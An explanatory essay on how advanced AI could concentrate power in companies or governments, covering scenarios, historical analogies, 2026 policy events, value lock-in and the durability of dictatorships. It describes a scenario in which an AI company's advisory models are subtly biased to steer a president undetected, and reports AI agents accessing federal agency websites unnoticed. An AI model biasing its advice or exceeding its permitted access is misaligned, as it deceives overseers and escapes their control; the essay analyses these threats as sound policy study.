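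But the city later regained some control. In 2018 New York became the first big American city to limit the number of ride-hailing cars, and set minimum pay for their drivers. Uber complied because its cars had to use the city's streets. A company that supplies AI over the internet from another country would be harder to control.

Private regulation can also win public trust. Bullock and colleagues praise Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, and anyone can inspect the code. But X's users cannot vote out its owner, who could change the system at any time.

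A weak state could soon give way to a despotic one, and people who had lived through years of disorder might welcome the change. Hammond compares Switzerland with Afghanistan, two mountainous countries with strong local loyalties. Swiss cantons govern many of their own affairs within a shared legal order, but Afghanistan's state was too weak to keep order, which let the Taliban impose it by force. Hammond also expects governments that see AI as a threat to their authority to be tempted by totalitarian control.

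### Companies that govern through the state

AI companies could also gain power while the state remains strong. Carvalho describes how the largest might merge with the security services. In this scenario, governments that fear foreign rivals and badly need growth give AI companies their own, looser set of rules. This helps the companies buy other businesses, including energy and logistics firms, until an "AI black hole" has absorbed much of the economy. By then the companies are too important to national security for the government to leave them alone, so they become public-private partnerships within the security state. They could punish a foreign country by cutting off its AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

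Governments have taken control of industry mainly during major wars. Ford, for example, built bombers during the Second World War and then went back to making cars. Carvalho argues that AI would matter to security in peacetime too, so a partnership between the state and AI companies might never end. The partnership would increase state capacity, but fewer people would have to agree before the state used that capacity.

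In *The Artificial State*, a 2024 essay in The New Yorker, the historian Jill Lepore gives that name to the company-owned digital systems that campaigns and businesses use to organise and automate political debate. These systems are not secret. Citizens still vote, but their part in politics shrinks to reacting to messages tested on people like them.

Lepore had earlier written a history of Simulmatics, a company that sorted American voters into 480 types and sold its predictions to John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign. Simulmatics greatly exaggerated its influence, and modern companies may do the same. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion had weak effects, which is another reason to doubt such claims. The argument that states are becoming dependent on companies is more convincing. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that public services are coming to rely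 on private AI models that handle people's data in ways outsiders can't see. A ministry that can't inspect the system it uses to assess benefit claims can't easily challenge its supplier.

### Elections that matter less

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar, describes how a democracy could keep its elections while a few people made the decisions. In its invented scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the president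 gives up. The models are subtly biased in Apex's favor, but the tools available to everyone else are too weak to detect it.

Elections matter less in this scenario, even though nobody cancels them or stages the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. This is partly because elections are too slow. If AI packed ten years of ordinary change into one, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of change, and voters would be judging decisions that were already irreversible. Lobbying and misinformation would weaken elections further.

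The scenario depends on a lot going wrong at once. The council's members would have to rely on one supplier for their security, data and advice, and Congress would have to let a secret body control most of the tax base. Congress could hold hearings or refuse funding without waiting for an election. Hadshar also accepts that progress might not accelerate in this way, and that strong competition could give many actors equally good AI.

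*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how one company could pull away from its competitors. The leading companies have been within a few months of one another. If AI capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival. If automated research cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead would amount to about six doublings, making the leader about 64 times as capable. The police and the army might then need the company's own AI to defend the country against that AI.

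A milder form of this dependence already exists. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. When Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, he refused.

Cotra suggests making companies sell any model they use internally, and training models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would have to check both. The first rule could be dangerous, since a company whose model is good at breaking into computers would have to sell it to anyone. One reader thought it more likely that the government would nationalise AI companies, at least partly, and that the president's staff would decide what values the models should have.

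### How governments subdue companies

A government that controls the courts and the police can usually win a direct confrontation with a company, because the company's owners live in some country and its data centres need land, power and permits. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they had halted his payment company's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, and Ma disappeared from public view for about three months.

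Democracies can also win disputes with technology companies. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked X after it defied court orders and failed to appoint a legal representative. Elon Musk, its owner, called the judge a dictator, but within six weeks the company had complied and paid its fines.

Business leaders often give way before a government has to act. In *How Monopoly Fascism Rose Again*, Knox (2026) recalls that Donald Trump spent much of his first term attacking Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post. After the 2024 election, Bezos praised Trump's victory and Amazon gave $1 million to his inauguration fund. Knox's broader subject is the alliance between monopolies and fascism. In Nazi Germany, the state clearly had more power than the companies in that alliance. In 1933 it forced Hugo Junkers, a leading aircraft maker, to hand over his patents and control of his companies.

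The East India Company is the best historical case of a trading company that ruled. *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) points to an essay by the historian William Dalrymple that uses it as a guide to corporate power today. By the early nineteenth century the company governed much of India and had a larger army than Britain's. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, yet Parliament gradually brought it under control. Parliament began regulating the company in 1773, when it needed a rescue loan, set up a board to supervise it in 1784, and ended its remaining trading monopoly in 1833. The British government took over India in 1858 after a huge rebellion.

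The East India Company never escaped the British state that had chartered it, but the state took 85 years to subdue it. A government facing a company whose AI improved every few weeks would have far less time. The transfer of power to the Crown also did not give the people of India self-government, since it replaced one distant ruler with another.

### How likely each outcome is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published by Forethought, estimates a roughly 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. They are less likely because such a leader would have to get past the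 company's own government, which could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

These figures are one author's judgements, with wide ranges, and some come from a simple model whose inputs are also guesses. They are conditional on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. If the first condition has an 80 per cent chance and the second a 70 per cent chance, the figures imply an overall risk from these routes of about 13 per cent.

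The comparison between the routes is more useful than the totals. It relies on governments having force that companies lack, and the cases of Ma and Junkers support this. But an alliance between a president and an AI company counts as a government route even if the company turns out to be the stronger partner.

### Governments and AI companies in 2026

Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. By that measure, neither the US government nor the AI companies clearly dominated the other in 2026.

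The sharpest conflict was between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

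The government could punish Anthropic but couldn't force it to comply. It also had another supplier within hours, so one company's refusal did little to limit what the military could do. But the government had banned a product that its forces were not ready to do without. When the war with Iran began the next day, the Maven system was still using Claude to suggest targets.

On 29 September, the companies' executives and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on terms that suited the companies. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that the accord's commitments are only "morally binding". They leave audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. A few days before the signing, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents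 accessed websites of two federal agencies mid-year without the company noticing. Outside the United States, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had just called for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The president had wanted light regulation anyway, so the accord does not simply show a government yielding to industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, points out that it also leaves neither side able to plausibly deny responsibility if things go wrong. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, so the White House was asking for more than it had in September.

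Other parts of government may be less friendly. Before the midterm elections, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) found AI executives preparing for a Democratic Congress. After the elections, WilmerHale told companies to expect more oversight from Congress and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A company that breaks a public promise can be sued for deceiving its customers, so state attorneys general may be able to enforce even a voluntary accord.

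In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which has long employed many of the world's best codebreakers, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The companies' AI had found weaknesses in methods used to protect data, and the companies had told the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

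In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Hardly anyone bought it, and strong encryption without government keys later became standard. Officials could not control encryption because researchers everywhere already knew the technique. They have a better chance of controlling discoveries made with AI while only a few companies, most of them American, can make them, but that chance will shrink as open models catch up.

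### Whether governments should lead

The essay *AGI and World Government* argues that governments have a better claim than companies to lead an AI project so far ahead that it could in practice govern the world. Voters can remove an elected government, and a constitution limits what it may do. A chief executive answers to a board and shareholders, and some founders hold enough votes to overrule both. Most people affected by a company's decisions have no say in them.

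The main objection to government control of the strongest AI is that a government already has an army, police and courts. The state can restrain a company that leads in AI, but there may be no outside institution that can restrain a state with the strongest AI. Forethought's estimates support this objection, since most of the risk involves heads of government. A national government's better claim to control AI also applies only within its borders. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, and nobody else could vote against a US government that controlled the strongest AI.

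The argument for elected government therefore supports giving governments authority over AI companies more than it supports having a president run the most powerful AI. Several companies could keep developing AI while Congress and the courts had the power to inspect and stop their work. The September accord gave that power to neither Congress nor the courts.

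## What a lasting shift towards the state would do to human values

A government that used the strongest AI without any check from a legislature or courts could do great harm even if it fell within a few decades, as most dictatorships have. If AI kept that government in power for centuries, its rule could also change what people care about and what they think is right.

### Why dictatorships have ended

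The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat*. He argues that totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of their subjects' lives, could have kept power with far less brutality. In his view, they used most of the brutality to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, rulers would still have a motive to remake people even if AI made control easier.

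In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of such regimes to outside competition, resistance at home and problems of succession. The table lists splits in the elite and loss of belief separately because AI would affect them differently.

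| Cause | Example | How AI might remove it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | Spain after Franco died in 1975 | Longer lives, or an AI that pursues the leader's aims | Disputes over what the leader wanted |
| Split in the elite | Army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | Loyal AI in place of officers and officials | Rivalry over who controls the AI |
| Revolt | Romania in 1989 | Surveillance and robot police | Sabotage |
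| Defeat in war | Vietnam drove out Cambodia's Khmer Rouge in 1979 | A large military lead, or very strong defences | Rivals with equally good AI |
| Loss of belief | The Soviet Union in the late 1980s | Indoctrination, and officials that are machines | Rulers who change their own minds |

The harshest regimes have rarely fallen to revolts by their own subjects. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed Hitler and Pol Pot. Better surveillance would have protected these rulers from revolt, which was not what ended their rule.

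In Caplan's account, succession is the hardest problem for a regime. A regime lasts longer if its future leaders never meet foreign ideas, but a country that shuts out foreign ideas falls behind its rivals. Mikhail Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe as a rising official in the 1970s and later wrote that the trips shook his belief in the Soviet system. AI could ease this dilemma, because a ruler who didn't age would need no successor, and AI systems could do the research needed to keep the country's technology up to date without sending anyone abroad. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a world government would have no rivals to fall behind.

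### How long a regime might last

Suppose a regime has the same chance *p* of ending every year. Its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ, and its median life is

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*)

A regime with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year has a median life of 34 years and about a 1 in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance of ending is 0.01 per cent, the median life is about 6,900 years and the chance of lasting a thousand years is 90 per cent.

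A regime could expect to last for thousands of years only if AI nearly eliminated every cause of collapse, including ones that nobody has thought of. Suppose each of the five causes in the table contributes 0.4 percentage points to a yearly risk of 2 per cent. If AI removed the risks from revolt and leaders' deaths, a regime's median lifespan would rise from 34 years to only 57. Removing four of the five causes would raise it to 173 years.

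A regime's yearly risk of falling jumps when a leader dies or a war begins, so treating it as constant is a strong assumption. Nobody knows what the risk would be under advanced AI, and this uncertainty makes a regime more likely to last a very long time than the average risk suggests. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the average is about 1 per cent, and a regime facing that risk every year would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. But the true chance is about 45 per cent, because the regime would probably last that long if its risk were the lower one.

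A regime's risk of losing power could also fall with time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. If each stage carries a 10 per cent risk of failure, the regime has a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven stages, or 1,270 years. If it instead faced that risk every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 650,000.

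Even this regime would fall eventually if every stage carried the same risk. To have a real chance of lasting forever, it would also have to make each stage less risky than the last. If the risk halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime would have an 81 per cent chance of never falling. No past government has come close to this, and a ruler might run out of ways to reduce the risk further.

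Estimates of the overall danger are guesses. In Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, partly because it expects other countries and the regime's citizens to resist.

### Keeping a goal fixed

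Rulers have never been able to enforce the instructions they leave for after their death. In his will, Henry VIII appointed a council of sixteen equals to govern England until his young son grew up. Within days of Henry's death in January 1547, the council put one of its members, Edward Seymour, in charge.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could solve this problem. In Forethought's summary, a dominant government would write a constitution, train an AI to understand and enforce it, and give that AI authority over all military and police machines, which would also stop anyone from building disloyal ones. The government would store copies of the AI in several places in case of an attack or accident. As the working systems learned and changed, it could reload the original AI and ask whether they still followed the original goals. MacAskill compares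 this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Even a perfect copy of a goal does not settle how it applies to something its author never considered. In 1791, for example, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. Madison thought it did not, but as president in 1816 he signed the law creating the second one. The AI could prevent a struggle for power by always giving a verdict, but a series of such verdicts could move the constitution far from what its authors intended.

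The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it and it still stops working properly. Hanson thinks permanent lock-in would require one power to gain an overwhelming lead very quickly, which he considers unlikely. But cities and firms are poor evidence about a system built to resist change, because few have tried to keep their values fixed.

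Even some who take lock-in seriously are unsure of it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest points of its author's own case that this century could be the most important in history, and calls the original treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### From central rule to people's values

If fewer people hold power, more depends on what those few value. Moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views against critics, which a world dictator never has to do. People who fight their way to absolute power are also more likely than average to be cruel or narcissistic. When several groups share power, they can strike bargains that give each what it values most, but a dictator has nobody to bargain with. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might still reflect carefully or give up power.

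Schools can pass on a ruler's doctrine. Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied new politics textbooks that reached Chinese provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who had used them viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, though the evidence on their behaviour was mixed. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that, half a century later, Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than Germans born earlier or later.

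East Germany's schools taught socialism for forty years. This did not make people loyal enough to save the regime, but Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that former East Germans still wanted more state support than West Germans did. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. A long period of central rule could therefore leave people wanting more from the state even after they had rejected the government that taught them to want it.

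Advanced AI might shape values much more directly. MacAskill expects most future minds to be artificial, with preferences chosen by their makers, and thinks parents or governments might eventually choose children's preferences too. A dictator who could choose citizens' preferences could ensure that they never wanted to rebel, and so would not need to watch them. Such a government would have complete descriptive legitimacy, because all its citizens would accept its rule, but their approval would not be evidence that it had the right to rule.

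Nationalism could narrow whose interests count. An AI that followed a constitution written for one nation might give no weight to foreigners, and its makers might not think to include animals or artificial minds that could suffer. But nationalism has also widened concern. A nineteenth-century peasant who learned to think of himself as Italian came to share a political community with millions of strangers outside his valley. The danger is that a state might permanently stop concern from widening beyond the nation.

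### Reforms that began with a few people

Many moral views that are now common began with small minorities. Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it an unalterable fact. OnlySky's *In praise of moral weirdos* recounts that Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, once stood in the snow with one leg and foot bare. When other Quakers worried about his health, he replied that they felt nothing for the slaves who went "all winter half clad" in their fields. The Quakers disowned Lay in 1738, but in 1776 Philadelphia's Quakers barred their members from owning slaves.

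In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses the abolition of slavery to argue that moral change depends on chance and on people's choices. According to HistPhil (2023), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown calls the origins of British abolitionism "deeply contingent". Britain had just lost its American colonies, and groups took up the cause for their own reasons. Evangelicals, for example, wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted a stronger identity as a denomination.

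Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill gives the Quakers too much credit and neglects other opponents of slavery, such as Adam Smith and Joseph Priestley. If that is right, abolition depended less on a few eccentrics than he suggests, but it still needed a society where people with very different beliefs could publish them.

A government that suppresses minority views can delay reform for a long time. Jeremy Bentham wrote an argument for legalising homosexuality around 1785 but never dared to publish it, and England did not change its law until 1967. By contrast, John Stuart Mill argued openly in Parliament in 1867 that women should have the vote. He lost by 196 votes to 73, but the campaign continued in public, and British women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

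These examples leave out the minority views that turned out badly. The Nazis were a tiny party in 1920, and less than 25 years later they were murdering millions. Free debate can spread terrible ideas as well as good ones, so the case for moral diversity depends on whether people can correct their mistakes. They are more likely to do so when critics are still free to speak and at least one other country has not made the same mistake.

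MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that liberalism, democracy and feminism were also gains the world could have lost. He does not want to freeze today's values, because later generations may find moral errors in them as serious as slavery. He favours what Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* calls a "morally exploratory world", which keeps as many options open as possible.

### Ideological fanaticism

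An online essay about the long-term risks of ideological fanaticism argues that the values of those in power matter more than the form of government. It defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of the world into good and evil people, and a willingness to use any violence that serves the cause. Martin Luther King had strong convictions but was not a fanatic by this definition, because he was open to evidence and rejected violence.

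The essay attributes 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical movements or governments, 60 per cent to totalitarian regimes and less than 3 per cent to democracies. The first two groups overlap heavily. It argues that fanaticism usually precedes totalitarianism, since Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their beliefs years before they built their regimes. The authors, who say they are not historians, made many of these classifications themselves.

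Fanatics have so far been bad at keeping power because they drive away scientists, quarrel with possible allies and ignore unwelcome evidence. But a fanatical government that obtained advanced AI early could lock in its values before these weaknesses made it lose power. Telling the AI to do what its owner would want after careful reflection might not help, because a fanatic may want to become more devout rather than more open-minded.

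The essay also reports an online survey about extreme punishment, which covered 3,082 adults in six countries. The analysis included only the 1,084 who met the quality criteria. Of these respondents, 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan wanted a hell to exist and gave other answers that supported endless punishment for at least 1 per cent of humanity. The share was 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. China's high figure suggests that religion is not the only source of such views.

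The exact percentages are not very reliable. The samples did not represent each country's population, the translations may have differed in meaning, and many people gave inconsistent answers. If the 1,084 participants were split equally among the countries, each country's figure would have a margin of error of about five or six percentage points. People who endorse hell in a survey may also be unwilling to create one.

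Even so, the figures help explain why the number of decision-makers matters. If 12 per cent of people would really choose endless torture for their enemies, a single ruler picked at random would have a 12 per cent chance of being one of them. On a randomly chosen council of nine, such people would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of forming a majority. A council drawn from one fanatical movement would not offer this protection.

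Some readers rejected the essay's focus on fanaticism. One argued that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism, among the worst atrocities in history, came from an imbalance of power, and that ideology is often just an excuse. Since anyone's values can change, this reader wanted to spread power out instead of trusting benevolent people with it. A co-author replied that the United States was overwhelmingly powerful from about 1990 to 2015, a fairly peaceful period. That example shows that dominance need not cause atrocities, but it is too short to show that dominance would stay harmless for centuries.

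An Indonesian reader pointed out that societies that consider themselves rational can also commit atrocities. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge that the United States supported. The same author answered that the purge was fanatical anti-communism and violated liberal principles. Another reader noted that communists excuse their own side's crimes in the same way.

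The essay estimates that 6 to 12 per cent of the world's people could count as fanatics, and expresses doubt that they should have an equal part in deciding humanity's future. Giving them a smaller part would require someone to decide who is a fanatic, and governments have often described peaceful critics that way.

### When central authority protects values

The history of abolition also supports the case for strong government. Campaigners changed British opinion, but it took the Royal Navy to seize about 1,600 slave ships and free about 150,000 people between 1808 and the 1860s. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire and to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending. Only a state with a large navy and good credit could have done both. In the United States, slavery ended because the federal government won a civil war.

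Some reforms came from rulers who answered to no voters. Such a ruler, if he agrees with a minority, can act without waiting for everyone else to be persuaded. Tsar Alexander II freed about 23 million Russian serfs in 1861. Turkey's one-party government gave women the vote in national elections in 1934, ten years before France did. Bismarck's Germany pioneered social insurance.

But states also protected slavery for centuries, and these rulers took the ideas they imposed from others. Russian writers had criticised serfdom for decades, and defeat in the Crimean War helped convince the tsar that Russia had fallen behind. Turkey's leaders copied European countries. A world state with no rivals and no free press would have faced no such pressure from critics or other countries.

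A central government can also protect dissenters from their neighbours. During the Second World War, schools in West Virginia expelled Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that West Virginia could not force them to salute. In this case, local control would have meant less diversity of belief.

Competition can damage values that everyone shares. A nineteenth-century mill owner who refused to employ young children had higher costs than one who did, and might have gone out of business. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, which protected decent owners as well as the children. No world government can yet set similar limits on competition between countries. MacAskill, as quoted by Overcoming Bias, fears that without any limits the ideologies that produce the most military power would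 suppress all others.

AI could make such competition much faster. Suppose a society that respects a value that slows its growth has 99 per cent of the world's output and grows by 1 per cent a year, while a ruthless society has the other 1 per cent and grows by 2 per cent. The ruthless society takes about 470 years to catch up. If AI raises the growth rates to 10 and 20 per cent, it takes about 53 years. The first society would have far less time to notice the danger and respond.

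Wei Dai doubts that a world dictator would be worse than a world without one. He argues that seizing power with AI might take more technical understanding and foresight than past coups did, and less of a will to dominate others. He also has a low opinion of the average person's values. Even in a free society, he suggests, very persuasive AI might replace human debate and destroy whatever has allowed people to make moral progress. A sufficiently wise ruler could set up new institutions to support that progress, while a competitive world might not be able to stop its own philosophical thinking from going wrong. AI's success against skilled debaters in an experiment makes his fear about persuasion plausible, though most of the effect faded within months.

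Dai is right that free debate won't necessarily survive AI. But the argument for a wise ruler only works if the ruler is in fact wise, and nobody could remove one who turned out to be foolish. Dai also accepts that competition between centres of power seems to have helped moral progress in the past.

MacAskill argues that the world might need to lock in a few institutions, such as free speech and limits on conquest, to prevent anyone from locking in a complete set of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox". Humanity could then spend centuries debating how to live before doing anything irreversible. Hanson answers that an authority strong enough to protect this debate could itself impose one set of values, and that expert discussion has rarely changed values much. The 1943 ruling shows that a central authority can protect dissent, but the Supreme Court had no army and relied on others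 to obey it. An AI that enforced free speech with its own police would be harder to resist if it misunderstood its task.

### Whether lock-in would be permanent

Rivalry between states is the main obstacle to permanent rule. A government that refuses to let its AI consider unwelcome ideas may fall behind one that allows it, as Soviet biology did when Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity. But rivalry protects people less if defence becomes much easier than attack. MacAskill points out that each state could then keep its territory, and its values, indefinitely. Different values would survive in different countries, but people in some of those countries might never encounter any values except their own state's.

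Sixteenth-century Germany had a settlement of this kind. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, each prince chose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could leave. The settlement preserved both faiths and lasted more than sixty years, until the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, but it failed to cope with Calvinism. A balance enforced by AI might last longer, though it would still have to cope with new beliefs.

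Rulers can also change their minds. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in about 260 BCE, and his inscriptions record his remorse at the slaughter. A ruler who lived for thousands of years would have many more chances to reconsider. But MacAskill warns that people may learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and that a zealot might choose to become unable to doubt. Many rulers would probably choose not to, since making their views permanent would limit their own power as well as everyone else's.

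A regime can survive while its leaders' successors move away from its original values. China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but it went from abolishing private business under Mao to admitting business owners as members in the early 2000s. AI successors could stay closer to the founder's aims, especially if the original system kept checking them. Even so, a regime could last for thousands of years while its values changed almost completely, so estimates of how long governments might survive are weak evidence of how long their values would last.

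A temporary regime can have permanent effects. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, according to MacAskill. The Inquisition hunted down the surviving Cathars, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. France stopped punishing heresy centuries ago, but the Cathars' churches never returned, and most of what historians know of their beliefs comes from their persecutors.
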